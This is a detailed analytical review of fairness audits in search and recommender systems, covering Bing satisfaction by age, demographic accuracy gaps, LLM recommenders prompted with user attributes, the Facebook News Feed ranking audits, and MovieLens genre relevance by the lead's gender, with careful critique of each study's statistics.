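High thresholds make it unlikely that habit alone explains the result for any one pair, but they don't remove the effect of habit from the total. Suppose two groups are equally satisfied, habit raises older users' graded utility by 0.1 on average, and differences within pairs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4. Without a threshold, 60% of pairs would favour the older user. With a threshold of 0.4, 68% of the pairs that differ by more than that would, because a small shift in a bell curve has its largest proportional effect in the tails. Since Bing's figures were all near 50%, any such distortion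 was probably small, unless a real difference in satisfaction cancelled it out.

#### What the audit has to assume

All three methods infer satisfaction from behaviour, so they can find a satisfaction gap only by assuming that there is no difference in meaning. Suppose that a measure is the sum of satisfaction and a habit typical of the group. Then

gap in the measure = gap in satisfaction + gap in habit

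Search logs contain only the gap in the measure. No adjustment for the type of query can split it into the other two parts.

Mehrotra and colleagues recognise that if older people read more slowly, they will stay on more pages for over 30 seconds whether or not the pages are good. One earlier laboratory study found no substantial difference in reading times between older and younger people, but another found a difference when the text mixed relevant and irrelevant material, as web pages often do.

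The researchers also applied the pairwise method to a competing search engine, using only page clicks from one week in November 2011. Older users again appeared slightly more satisfied. Because two companies had developed the engines independently, the researchers suspect that the trend reflects unmeasured differences between age groups rather than a real difference in satisfaction. Their conclusion that men and women are equally satisfied likewise assumes that no unmeasured difference in habits is hiding a difference in satisfaction.

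### Whose behaviour recommenders predict best

Research on recommenders has mostly looked for gaps in accuracy between groups of users. In a typical test, researchers hide part of each user's history, use the rest to generate a ranked list of recommendations, and check how near the top the hidden items appear. A recommended item counts as a mistake if the user would have loved it but never came across it. The test measures how well the system predicts what people consumed, which is only indirect evidence of how satisfied they would be with the list.

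Researchers usually report the average over all users, which can hide complete failures for some of them. *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation* (Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz, 2023) tested a matrix factorisation method on 1,500 users. The average accuracy score was 0.061, but the median was 0.021. The score was at least 0.173 for the top tenth of users and zero for the bottom tenth. The average doesn't show whether the users at the bottom mostly belong to one group.

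A system can also raise its average score by pleasing the largest group. *The demographics of cool*, an early study of this problem, tested recommenders in two domains and found that several methods were more accurate for the dominant demographic groups, which raised the methods' overall scores without benefiting other users.

Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018) compared how accurate recommendations were for different groups of users in *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, using film ratings from MovieLens and listening records from the music site Last.fm. Accuracy differed between men and women in both sources and between age groups in one. Larger groups sometimes received more accurate recommendations, but not always, so a lack of data about small groups can't be the whole explanation.

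*Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (Neophytou et al., 2021) repeated and extended the analysis. Accuracy was lower for women than for men, fell steadily with age, and was higher for users from countries with more people in the data. The paper plots these gaps without tabulating them, so their direction is clearer than their size. All the gaps were statistically significant, but even a tiny gap can be significant in a dataset as large as Last.fm's.

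#### Usage and popularity

In the study by Neophytou and colleagues, the amount users had used the service and the popularity of what they consumed also strongly predicted accuracy. Both varied between demographic groups.

Differences in usage alone could produce a gender gap in accuracy. Suppose accuracy is 0.30 for heavy users and 0.10 for light users, whatever their gender. If 60% of men and 40% of women are heavy users, accuracy will average 0.22 for men and 0.18 for women. Women as a group would get worse recommendations, even though the recommender is equally accurate for men and women with the same level of use. The remedy would be to improve recommendations for light users.

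Adjusting for usage can also hide real differences in how well a service works for different groups. People who get poor recommendations may stop using the service, and their short histories then appear to be the cause. A single set of past records cannot show whether the poor recommendations or the low usage came first.

Popularity affects the test as well as the recommender. Most of the hidden items are popular, so a system can score well by recommending popular items. Such a system will score poorly for someone with unusual tastes, but so may a better one that suggests obscure films they would enjoy but have not yet seen. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from the test. Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues describe the interaction between popularity and demographic gaps as complex and likely harmful. In one MovieLens dataset, the users with the least popular tastes also had the longest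 histories, so the effects of usage and popularity can work against each other.

### When a language model learns a user's age or gender

A large language model can recommend things from a written request alone, so researchers can easily test whether its suggestions change when they add a word about the user to the request.

In *Uncertainty and Fairness Awareness in LLM-Based Recommendation Systems*, Sah, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model now several generations old. They asked it for 25 titles for a fan of a given film director or musician, then repeated the request for "a female fan", "a Buddhist fan" and so on. They measured the similarity of two lists by dividing the number of titles they shared by the number of different titles across both. Two lists of 25 that share 20 titles contain 30 different titles, so their similarity is 20/30, or 0.67.

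The table shows the difference in average similarity between the group whose list was closest to the neutral list and the group whose list was furthest from it.

| Attribute in the request | Films | Music |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Continent | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Occupation | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Race | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Age | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Gender | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Age and gender produced much smaller differences than religion. But this measure shows only how evenly the changes fall across groups, so the gender figure would be zero if "male" and "female" each replaced half of the list.

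*Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro, 2026) tested three small open models on 300 users of Microsoft News and 300 users of a job site. Each request listed ten items from the user's history and asked for five more. The researchers replaced "this user" with a pronoun or with a role that suggests an age, such as "a senior citizen". For news, the unevenness between age groups was close to zero, but only because every role had changed the suggestions almost completely.

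Rotar and colleagues also measured how closely the suggestions matched what users went on to click, which few such tests do. These are the scores for news with the basic request, where 1 would be a perfect match:

| Description of the user | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| "this user" | 0.601 | 0.609 | 0.577 |
| "her" | 0.599 | 0.599 | 0.574 |
| "him" | 0.598 | 0.604 | 0.580 |
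| "a senior citizen" | 0.600 | 0.569 | 0.502 |
| "a parent of young children" | 0.576 | 0.521 | 0.458 |

Pronouns made almost no difference, but calling the user a parent lowered Mistral's score by about a fifth. The result shows that the models relied on the description at the expense of the user's history, which would harm anyone a system describes wrongly. It does not show that Mistral serves real parents badly. The data were anonymous, and the researchers gave every user each description in turn, so most of the users described as parents of young children probably weren't.

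Telling the models to be fair had mixed effects. On one measure, this made Llama's job suggestions 74% more even across age roles. But when the fairness instruction mentioned gender and the request contained "her", the models suggested a disproportionate number of stories about women, such as those about women's sport.

#### Is a changed list a worse list?

If mentioning a user's gender or age changes the list of recommendations, the new list may reflect a stereotype, or it may suit the user better. *A Normative Framework for Benchmarking Consumer Fairness* (Deldjoo and Nazary, 2024) therefore compares how much users benefit from each list. It measures how many of the suggestions are items the user is known to like, or how well the list ranks those items, then subtracts the result for a neutral list made without the personal information. In the paper's example, mentioning gender raises men's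 benefit by 0.12 and lowers women's by 0.15, a disparity of 0.27. Its experiment on MovieLens found significant deviations by age, particularly when the request included more examples.

This is a better test than comparing titles, but as *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) points out, it depends on accurate estimates of what users prefer. Those estimates usually come from past ratings or behaviour. If the same behaviour means different things in different groups, the size of the error in the estimated benefits will differ between groups.

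Such tests also leave out people who keep their details private. For example, *Stairway to Fairness* (2025) compares fairness measures for language-model recommenders by gender, age and other attributes, but excludes MovieLens users who did not state their gender, age or occupation.

### Does the same behaviour mean the same thing?

To test whether the same behavior means different things in different groups, researchers need to know what each user did, what the user said about the item, and which group the user belongs to. Very little published evidence combines all three, and the studies of accuracy and of language models described above do not. There is too little evidence to say whether a click or a completed view is a weaker sign of satisfaction for women than for men, or for older people than for younger ones.

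The closest evidence on gender comes from a three-week experiment on a short-video platform in Asia in late 2023. Zhang, Goh and colleagues randomly assigned about 400,000 users to see the comments under videos ranked either with or without the viewer's gender as an input (*The Effect of Gender-Aware Curation Algorithms on User Engagement*).

Using gender raised the time people spent reading comments by 1.0%, with no difference between men and women. But women became 2.6% more likely to post a comment, while men became 3.5% less likely. Women had been 25% less likely than men to comment, so these changes would narrow the gap to about 20%.

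A platform that treated both reading and commenting as signs of satisfaction would reach contradictory conclusions about the men, who read more and wrote less. Zhang and colleagues suggest that men comment to stand out, so they have less reason to write when the comments they see already express their views. They suggest that women comment to feel part of a community, which like-minded comments encourage. If so, the same comment could express one user's agreement or another's wish to differ. However, the experiment mainly measured engagement and did not establish whether either group was more satisfied.

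How well reposts reflect users' values may also depend on their politics. In a study of X, Epstein and colleagues found that reposts matched Democrats' stated values more closely than Republicans', but the sample was small and the difference could be due to chance.

POPROX, a news platform built for research, could provide better data because it surveys its readers about their satisfaction and, every few weeks, about their personal characteristics. But the readers are unpaid volunteers, and *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports very low engagement with the weekly surveys. If few readers answer, there may not be enough data to compare groups, and those who answer may differ from those who don't.

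Large platforms can much more easily collect enough survey answers to compare groups of users. Meta's study of the intention to return combined tens of thousands of survey answers with records of users' behaviour and age group. If about 70% of people are satisfied after finishing a video, roughly 1,350 answers from each of two groups would usually be enough to detect a difference of five percentage points. A difference in answers could still partly reflect how each group uses a rating scale.

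## Differences by who made the post: the Facebook audits

A recommender can also treat content creators unequally. If a user equally wants to see posts from two friends but the feed ranks one friend's posts lower, that friend loses some of their audience. To test whether this affects some groups more than others, researchers need each post's position, the user's rating of it, and the social groups of the user and the creator. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) collected this data on Facebook in the United States and India. Posts by people of the user's own race or religion appeared about one position higher than posts by others that the user wanted to see just as much.

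The researchers argue that the gap arises because people favour their own group more when they choose quickly, and a ranker learns this habit from those choices. They use "preference" to mean what people would choose after some thought. The evidence for the gap is stronger than the evidence that quick choices cause it.

### The choice model

In the study's model, u is a post's utility to the user, and g is 1 if an out-group member made the post and 0 if an own-group member did. The chance that the user engages with the post is

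chance of engagement = 1 / (1 + exp(−u(1 − bg)))

where exp(x) means eˣ. The number b is the out-group penalty. It is at least zero when people choose slowly, and larger when they choose quickly. For own-group posts g is zero, so b has no effect.

The table shows what the formula gives if b is 0.1 for slow choices and 0.4 for quick ones. These values are invented.

| Utility of the post | Own-group post | Out-group post, slow choice | Out-group post, quick choice |
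|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 86% | 77% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| −2 | 12% | 14% | 23% |

The top row matches the theory, but the bottom row contradicts it. Multiplying utility by (1 − bg) also moves negative utility closer to zero, so in the model people become more likely to engage with out-group posts they don't want. This is a serious problem because any post with less than an even chance of engagement has negative utility in the model, and most posts in a real feed are below that level. In the study's experiments, people chose only 13% to 19% of the films they saw.

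Subtracting the penalty, so that u(1 − bg) becomes u − bg, solves the problem. With b at 0.4, the chance in the bottom row then falls from 12% to 8%. For their argument, the researchers need only the simpler assumption that haste makes people less likely to engage with out-group posts.

### How pooling spreads and enlarges the penalty

A platform uses reactions to similar posts to predict how a user will react to a new one. This can lower the ranking of out-group posts even for users who treat both groups alike. Suppose everyone engages with 10% of own-group posts, and half of users also engage with 10% of out-group posts while the other half engage with only 6%. A model that pools all users predicts 8% for out-group posts and ranks them lower for everyone. Similarly, if people avoid only some kinds of out-group posts and the model can't tell the kinds apart, it ranks them all lower.

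Pooling can also enlarge the penalty. Agan and colleagues simulate posts whose click rates depend on the maker's group, on features that the model can observe, and on features that it can't. Being own-group adds one percentage point to a post's click rate. The effect of the observed features has a standard deviation of one point, and that of the unobserved features has a standard deviation of five. In random pairs of one own-group and one out-group post, the own-group post ranks first about 55% of the time by actual click rate and about 76% of the time by the model's predictions. The predictions leave out the largest source of differences between posts, so the small group difference determines the order of many more pairs.

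The researchers add that this makes bias easier to detect. With 1,000 simulated posts, the average p-value (the chance of seeing a gap this large if there were really none) fell from 0.030 for clicks to 0.002 for predictions. The lower p-value is misleading because the predictions come from a regression on the same clicks. They reproduce the average gap in those clicks exactly, including any part due to chance, and reduce only the scatter around it. If the true gap were zero, the test on predictions would still report a significant gap about 70% of the time in a large sample. A gap in a ranker's predictions does affect the people it ranks lower, but it adds no evidence that users were biased.

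### The film-choice experiments

To test the effect of haste directly, Agan and colleagues asked people recruited online to choose four films from a list of 42, with the promise of a link to watch one of them. Each film came with a real review and the name of somebody recommending it, such as "Amanda A." The researchers used names that suggested a race and gender and assigned them to films at random, so the quality of the films could not explain a preference for certain names. The page showed three films at a time, and participants could load more.

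Half of the participants had five minutes, a warning that this was not much time, and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. The others had fifteen minutes and a slower clock. One experiment had 981 participants, recruited to reflect the racial make-up of the United States, and another had 753 white men.

The researchers then trained a separate ranker on the choices from each condition. Each ranker's inputs included the film's rating, whether it was in the participant's favourite genre, and the race and gender of both the participant and the recommender. They tested the rankers on participants whose choices they had left out of the training data.

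| Own-group advantage | Mixed sample (981) | White men (753) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing a film, not rushed | 1.4 points | 0.8 points |
| Chance of choosing a film, rushed | 3.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Position in the ranking learned from unrushed choices | about 1 place higher | 1.9 places higher |
| Position in the ranking learned from rushed choices | 2.7 places higher | 3.3 places higher |

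The mixed sample supports the theory. Participants with plenty of time chose 17.8% of the films recommended by out-group members, and only those in a hurry clearly preferred films recommended by their own group. The paper's regression gives slightly different figures for this preference, 0.9 points without the rush and 3.0 with it. The 2.1-point difference has a standard error of 1.0, so it is only just statistically significant.

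The white men showed no detectable preference in either condition, and rushing them made no detectable difference (−0.3 points, standard error 1.2). The data are still compatible with a preference of up to about 2.5 points. If both experiments measured the same effect of haste, the best combined estimate would be about 1.1 points (standard error 0.8), which does not rule out zero effect.

Both rankers trained on the white men's choices still favoured own-group recommenders. Agan and colleagues take this as evidence that an algorithm can reveal or magnify a bias too small to see in the choices. The result may also be due to chance, since a flexible model with direct access to race and gender will pick up accidental patterns. The ranker trained on rushed choices had the larger gap even though the rushed men had a slightly smaller preference, so the rankings did not simply reproduce the average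 preference.

The experiments can't separate race from gender either, because the researchers counted a recommender as own-group if the name matched the participant's race or gender. For a white man, the out-group therefore contained only women who were not white.

The five-minute limit may also have been too long. In the mixed sample, rushed participants took 3.8 minutes on average and the others 5.7. The team has since planned a larger test, described in a trial registration also titled *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, 2025), with two new runs of 1,600 white men each. Rushed participants get five minutes in one run and one minute in the other, because the researchers do not know how much pressure makes people choose automatically. Each run could detect an effect of haste of about 2.1 points, the size found in the mixed sample. The registration was last updated in July 2025 and contains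 no results.

### The News Feed audit in the United States

In 2020 the researchers interviewed 662 American Facebook users by video call. Each user shared their screen and rated the first 60 posts in their News Feed, excluding advertisements, from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"). The interviewer noted each post's position and the poster's apparent race. Own-group posts were those by people of the user's race. The analysis covers 28,747 posts by people, excluding those by companies.

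Black participants tended to use higher numbers than others, so the researchers rescaled each person's ratings by subtracting that person's average and dividing by the standard deviation. They then estimated

places above average = −0.65 + 1.19 × own-group + 1.69 × rating

where own-group is 1 for a post by somebody of the user's race and 0 otherwise. At equal ratings, own-group posts ranked 1.19 places higher, with a standard error of 0.208. They were also 2.2 percentage points more likely to be among the first ten posts.

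The own-group advantage was as large as the effect of raising a post's rating by 0.7 standard deviations, or a little over one point on the seven-point scale. That comparison makes the gap sound larger than it is, because ratings account for only about 1% of the variation in position among these 60 posts. The relationship between ratings and position might be stronger across all the posts Facebook could have shown, since the feed had probably already left out many that the user would have skipped.

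Users did not want to see own-group posts more than other posts. About 25% of posts from each group fell in the top quarter of ratings. Adjusting for ratings therefore barely changed the gap in position, which was 1.22 places before the adjustment. Noisy ratings can distort this kind of adjustment, but here the ratings hardly differed between groups.

The standard error is probably too small. It is about the size it would be if all 28,747 posts were independent, but they came from 662 feeds, and some friends presumably posted several times. But the true standard error would have to be almost three times as large to make the American result statistically insignificant.

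The participants were 27 years old on average, more than two-thirds were women, and about 40% were Asian. When the researchers reweighted the data to match the American population by gender, race, age and education, the gap stayed at 1.19 places, but its standard error doubled to 0.415.

### Friend suggestions and the Indian audit

The researchers also looked at People You May Know, the Facebook feature that suggests new friends. They expected people to think harder about adding a friend than about liking a post, and so expected this algorithm to have learned less bias. In a survey of 300 Facebook users, people reported thinking more about friend suggestions on all nine measures, which included carefulness, mental effort and time taken. The difference was modest, at 0.22 standard deviations for the measures combined.

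For the audit, 436 of the American participants went through their first 60 friend suggestions. The researchers found no detectable own-group advantage.

They then repeated both audits in India with 200 users, recruited mostly through colleges, and defined groups by religion instead of race. Most participants were Hindu or Muslim. Interviewers judged the religion of each poster and each suggested friend by name, since names usually distinguish Hindus from Muslims in India.

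The table shows how many places higher own-group items ranked at equal ratings, with standard errors in brackets.

| | News Feed | Friend suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.19 (0.208) | −0.24 (0.217) |
| United States, reweighted to match the population | 1.19 (0.415) | 0.35 (0.445) |
| India | 1.11 (0.398) | 0.15 (0.347) |

Finding a gap in one algorithm and none in the other does not establish that the two algorithms differ. In the unweighted American data, they clearly differ, by 1.43 places. In the Indian data, the difference is 0.96 places, with a standard error of about 0.53 if the two estimates are independent, so it could be due to chance. The difference in the reweighted American data could also be due to chance.

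The Indian News Feed result is also more fragile than the American one. The analysis again appears to treat posts as independent, and a standard error 1.5 times as large would make the result statistically insignificant. Own-group posts were also not detectably more likely to be among the first ten.

### Do out-group posts pay twice?

Agan and colleagues suggest that out-group posts suffer a "double penalty", because the feed places them lower and users then pass over more of those they do see. They support this with the share of own-group posts at three points in the American data:

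| Posts | Own-group share |
|---|---|
| The ten or so that users most wanted to see | 44.7% |
| The first ten that News Feed showed | 50.5% |
| The ten that users had most recently reacted to or commented on | 59.9% |

The shares may not be comparable, although they rise as the theory predicts. Own-group posts made up 60.1% of all posts by people in the audit, more than any figure in the table. Among posts by people in the first ten places, the share was about 63%, calculated from the paper's other results. The figure of 50.5% can be reproduced only if the total also includes posts by companies, which have no race.

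How to interpret the jump to 59.9% depends on whether that figure includes company posts. If it counts only posts by people, users engaged with own-group posts about as often as one would expect from how common they were, and there is no sign of a second penalty. If it includes company posts, some of the increase may be because people react more to their friends than to companies. An earlier version of the study, in Davenport (2022), *Essays on Imperfect Humans and Imperfect Algorithms*, instead charts how far own-group posts exceeded their base rate. That is a better comparison if both counts treat company posts the same way.

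Another film experiment gives cleaner evidence that ranking affects choices. In it, 757 white men chose films under time pressure. They saw the films either in random order or in the order set by a ranker trained on data from the white men who were rushed in the earlier experiment. In random order, participants were 0.9 percentage points more likely to choose an own-group film, a difference that could be due to chance. In the ranker's order, the difference was 3.6 points. Position can therefore produce an own-group advantage among people who otherwise show no clear preference.

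The size of that effect won't carry over to Facebook. The ranker put own-group films 8.3 places higher, about as much as it promoted films in the participant's favourite genre. News Feed's gap was a little over one place in 60.

### Is hasty choice the cause?

If haste causes the gap, a platform could use the difference between quick and deliberate actions to correct its scores, as Agan and colleagues propose. This correction might not help if the gap has another cause.

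News Feed and People You May Know differ in much more than how fast people choose. News Feed ranks posts by existing friends, while People You May Know ranks people the user has not yet added. Agan and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how either algorithm works and that comparing the two does not isolate the effect of haste.

Closeness is a plausible alternative explanation. A feed may favour friends the user often interacts with, and for many people those friends are disproportionately of their own race or religion. The feed would then rank a close friend's post above a distant acquaintance's, even if the user wanted to see both equally.

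The researchers tested part of this explanation by asking some participants how they knew each poster. Among posts by people outside the family, own-group posts still ranked 1.16 places higher (standard error 0.448), so family ties can't explain the gap. But the researchers separated only family from everyone else, which put best friends in the same category as former colleagues, even though participants had also rated how well they knew each poster.

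*Authenticity and exclusion* (2024) simulates a network in which a minority makes up 20% of users and people connect mostly with their own group. Recommendations strengthen the ties between users who interact, and stronger ties lead to more recommendations. The system recommended the minority's posts on professional topics only 72% as often as comparable posts by the majority. This disadvantage grew over time, but not under other recommendation rules. The simulated gap comes from group size, ties and interests, so a similar gap on Facebook does not necessarily mean that anyone chose in haste.

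The poster's race could also affect ranking regardless of the user's race. The main regression includes whether the poster and user belong to the same group, but not which group the poster belongs to. If posts by white people ranked higher for everybody, perhaps because they drew more comments, white users would appear to have an own-group advantage. Users of other races would show the opposite, but they might not cancel it out in a sample where white users were one of the two largest groups.

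#### Familiarity is not desire

In the audits, users said how much they wanted to see each post, but for friend suggestions they said how familiar they were with the person, from 1 to 7. Familiarity can differ from wanting to add someone on Facebook, since people may know a neighbour well and not want to add them, or want to add somebody they have met once.

In friend suggestions, own-group and out-group people therefore ranked about equally when they were equally familiar to users. The audit can't show that they ranked equally when users were equally keen to add them. The choice of question hardly affects the estimated gap, since the two groups' average positions were almost identical even before the adjustment (30.4 and 30.3). But if users would rather have added out-group people from the list, equal positions would still be a bias against them that the audit would miss.

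Both audits also cover only the first 60 items. An algorithm could leave many out-group people off the list and then rank the rest fairly.

#### Whether users hid their preferences

Participants rated posts aloud while an interviewer watched. Some may have overstated their interest in posts by friends of another race to avoid looking prejudiced. If so, the equal ratings would be inaccurate, and the feed's order might be closer to what users wanted.

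Agan and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that users hid a bias in their ratings. They did not tell participants that the study was about race, and when they asked 50 people what they thought its purpose was, nobody mentioned race. They also argue that users would have needed to keep a running tally of their ratings for each group to hide a bias. Finally, they see no reason why people would misreport their preferences about posts but not about friend suggestions.

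The first reply is the most persuasive. People can be a little generous each time they see a Black friend's post without keeping a tally. The comparison with friend suggestions is even weaker, because "How familiar are you with this person?" is a factual question, and an honest answer reveals no prejudice.

For politeness to explain the whole gap, however, users would have had to inflate their ratings of out-group posts considerably, by about 0.7 standard deviations on average. This estimate is based on the measured link between ratings and position. Less inflation would be enough if noise in the ratings makes that link look weaker than it is.

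A study could avoid relying on ratings by comparing identical posts. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) does this on Bluesky, a social network where users can choose among feeds built by other people. It compares the positions of posts with identical text in the same feed at the same moment, using 64,853 sets of copies, so any difference in rank can't come from the wording. The audit tests whether rank differs for authors who are new to a feed, but not whether it differs by race or religion.

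## Differences in stereotyped film genres

The Facebook audits compared posts that users equally wanted to see. Mehrotra and Vishnoi made a similar comparison for films in genres that people associate with men or women. On MovieLens, films led by men scored almost three times as high for action as films led by others, although users rated the two sets about equally. For romance, films led by men scored lower than the others.

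This is weak evidence of bias because the scores estimate what a film contains, not how much people like it, and it is unclear which films the averages cover.

### The MovieLens comparison

The comparison uses MovieLens 20M, a dataset of 20 million ratings of 27,278 films, made by 138,493 users between 1995 and 2015 (GroupLens, *ml 20m README*, 2016). It also includes a copy of the Tag Genome, the table of tag relevance scores. Mehrotra and Vishnoi inferred the gender of each film's lead from their name, which gave 6,612 films led by men and 1,990 led by others.

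| Genre | Relevance, led by men | Relevance, led by others | Rating, led by men | Rating, led by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.0604 | 0.0213 | 3.11 | 3.04 |
| Western | 0.0093 | 0.0027 | 3.38 | 3.36 |
| Romance | 0.0306 | 0.0689 | 3.37 | 3.31 |

Romances not led by men score more than twice as high as those led by men, which rules out a uniform penalty on films without male leads. The scores could still follow a stereotype, with a film losing relevance when its lead doesn't fit the genre. But the same pattern would appear if men led more of the action films and westerns and women led more of the romances. Ratings are slightly higher for films led by men in all three genres, including romance.

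Ratios make the contrast between relevance and ratings look larger than it is. Films led by men have relevance scores 2.8 times as high for action, but the gap is only 0.039, or 3.9% of the 0-to-1 scale. The rating gap of 0.07 stars is 1.6% of the 0.5-to-5 scale. For westerns, the relevance and rating gaps are 0.7% and 0.4% of their scales. Average relevance scores are close to zero, so a small difference produces a large ratio. Average ratings are in the middle of their scale, so the same ratio would need a gap of several stars.

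Inferring gender from names also causes errors. Random errors would mix the two groups and shrink the gaps, so they can't explain the pattern. Errors concentrated in one genre could distort the pattern, for example if the method often misclassified names from a country that makes many action films.

### What the argument for bias assumes

To conclude from these averages that the relevance scores are biased, one has to accept three claims:

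- Films of the same genre receive different relevance scores depending on who leads them.
- The ratings show that users value the two sets of films about equally.
- Films that users value equally should have equal relevance scores.

The last claim is false for tag relevance, and the other two are uncertain.

### Equally good films can differ in content

Besides relevance scores, MovieLens gives each film one or more all-or-nothing genre labels. *Grumpier Old Men*, for example, is labelled comedy and romance, and *Waiting to Exhale* is labelled comedy, drama and romance. Because the labels don't show degree, two films can share one and differ greatly in how strongly they belong to the genre.

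Suppose a man leads a spy film that consists mostly of chases, and a woman leads a boxing film that is half fights and half family drama. Both are labeled "action" and average 3.1 stars. Relevance scores for "action" of 0.9 for the spy film and 0.5 for the boxing film would be correct. If women more often lead films that mix action with something else, their action films will have lower average relevance even if every score is accurate. These scores would work well for a user who asks MovieLens for a film with more action.

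The Facebook audits avoided this problem because News Feed's order was meant to reflect what each user would want to see. When a score is meant to predict a person's response, unequal scores at equal ratings are a real divergence, but tag relevance does not predict anyone's response.

#### How tag relevance could still be biased

Tag relevance could be a biased measure of content, and one possible cause is missing evidence. The model relies partly on users' tags and on reviews. MovieLens 20M contains 465,564 uses of tags, an average of 17 per film, and less popular films probably have fewer. If fewer people watch action films led by women, the model has less evidence that these films contain action and may score them too low.

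The other possible cause is bias in the answers people supplied for training. Viewers might consider the same fight less of an action scene when a woman wins it. A model trained to match their answers would learn the same bias.

Researchers could test for the first problem with the data GroupLens released for the 2021 version of the Tag Genome, which includes each film's actors and users' survey answers about how well tags fit films. They could take films that people judged to contain equal amounts of action and check whether the model gives lower action scores to the ones with a female lead.

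The test would be weak for any single tag. With about 40,000 surveyed film-tag pairs and more than a thousand tags, the average tag has survey answers for only about 35 films. If men lead 77% of those films, as in Mehrotra and Vishnoi's data, only about eight would have a lead who is not a man. Common tags such as "action" may have more answers, but researchers would probably have to combine many tags.

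Comparing the model with survey answers would not detect a bias in the answers themselves. To detect one, researchers would need a measure of content that does not depend on viewers' impressions, such as minutes of fighting. They could also randomly assign the lead's gender in written plots, as Stroube and Waguespack did, and ask readers how much action each plot contains.

### Which films do the averages cover?

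According to the caption, Mehrotra and Vishnoi averaged the relevance scores within each genre. Westerns led by men would then have an average relevance of 0.0093 for "western", on a scale where 1 means strongly relevant.

This is implausibly low compared with a small sample of the scores. LensKit's *Loading Data*, the documentation for a toolkit used in recommender research, lists scores for the first five films in MovieLens 20M and six tags. Film 1, which LensKit's source code identifies as *Toy Story*, scores 0.023 for "zombies". The lowest of the 30 scores is 0.013, for *Waiting to Exhale* and the same tag. If the caption and the scale are both right, the average western led by a man scores lower as a western than *Toy Story* does for "zombies".

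The average rating for films led by men is 3.11 for action, 3.38 for westerns and 3.37 for romance. These averages would be the same if the ratings covered all the films in each group, so the ratings must depend on the genre in some way. The relevance scores, however, may be averages over every film in the group, whatever its genre. In that case, the relevance and rating columns describe different sets of films.

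#### When a ratio counts westerns

An average over all films depends heavily on how many of them are westerns. Suppose that 68 of the 6,612 films led by men are westerns, along with 6 of the 1,990 led by others. Every western has a relevance of 0.9 and every other film has a relevance of zero. The averages are then

68 × 0.9 / 6,612 = 0.0093

6 × 0.9 / 1,990 = 0.0027

These invented counts reproduce the published figures exactly, even though every western has the same score. The ratio of 3.4 comes entirely from casting, since westerns make up 1.03% of the films led by men and 0.30% of the rest. The gap would therefore reflect who gets to lead a western, not how the model scores westerns. The average rating of 3.36 for westerns led by others would also be based on only six films.

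This explanation also has a problem, because films without a property do not score zero in the Tag Genome. The 30 scores that LensKit prints for five films average 0.042, although they cover tags such as "007" and "zombies" that plainly don't fit those films. If "western" is scored like those tags, its average over all films would also be above 0.0093.

Mehrotra and Vishnoi may therefore have processed the scores first, perhaps by setting low values to zero or by rescaling them. If they rescaled the scores, the caption could still be correct. Dividing every score for a genre by the same number lowers the averages but leaves the ratio between the two groups unchanged, so the gap could be a real difference between films of the same genre.

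The published figures could have come from more than one calculation, and it is still unclear which was used. Checking the code that produced the averages would settle this. Until then, the claim that films of the same genre score differently depending on who leads them is unproven.

#### Recalculating the gap

Other researchers could also recalculate the gap from public data. The GroupLens files contain the relevance scores, the genre labels, and an identifier that links each film to its IMDb page, which lists the cast. A researcher could select the films labeled "western", find each film's lead, and average the relevance scores and the ratings over the same films.

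It would help to publish the full range of scores as well as the averages, as Ekstrand and colleagues advise for recommender research in general. A chart of the scores in each group would show whether the lower average comes from fewer westerns or from westerns with lower scores.

If individual films score too low for their content, a platform can correct the scores. But if the scores are right and few women lead westerns, changing the scores would make them less accurate. The platform could still show more of the westerns that women lead, but it would do so because of the history of casting, not because of an error in the model.

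### Do similar ratings mean equal value?

The ratings also come from a selected audience, because users mostly rate films they chose to watch. MovieLens 20M contains about 0.5% of the almost 3.8 billion ratings possible with 138,493 users and 27,278 films.

The average also depends on how many men and women are in that audience. An older dataset, MovieLens 1M, records each user's gender. *MovieLens 1M Dataset*, a notebook that analyses it, lists some of the films with the largest gaps between men's and women's average ratings:

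| Film | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* | 3.49 | 4.22 |
| *The Longest Day* | 3.41 | 4.03 |
| *Grease* | 3.98 | 3.37 |
| *Little Women* | 3.87 | 3.32 |

The first two are a western and a war film, *Grease* is a romantic musical, and *Little Women* is a family drama, so these gaps follow the usual stereotypes. These films are extreme cases, and most films divide men and women less.

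Raising the share of women among the raters of *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* by ten percentage points would lower its average rating by 0.07 stars. That equals the rating gap in MovieLens 20M between action films led by men and other action films. A difference in audience could therefore create or hide a gap of this size. If action films led by women attract more women, and women rate action films lower on average than men do, these films would have lower average ratings than those led by men even if each viewer liked both equally.

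MovieLens 20M doesn't record users' age or gender, so it can't be used alone to adjust for this. MovieLens 1M would allow the adjustment, but 72% of its 6,040 users are men, so some films have few ratings from women.

If prejudice also lowers the ratings of films led by women, similar averages would mean that those films are better. But the men who avoid such films might have rated them even lower, so their absence may raise the films' average ratings. We cannot tell from the averages which effect is larger.

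One remedy is to ask people about films they did not choose. The University of Waterloo's *ml 32m ext readme* describes a newer extension of MovieLens in which 51 participants reported how familiar they were with each film and how interested they were in watching it. These stated preferences are the dataset's "relevance judgments", which are unrelated to tag relevance.

Such answers could show interest in a film among people who would never have rated it. They still don't measure satisfaction, because somebody can look forward to a film and be disappointed. The 51 participants also gave too few answers to compare westerns led by men with the much smaller number led by others.

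### Which genres do men and women prefer?

The argument also assumes that action and westerns are associated with men and romance with women. *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems* (Roy, Shen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 401 men and 229 women on how much they liked each of 21 genres, from "not at all" to "extremely".

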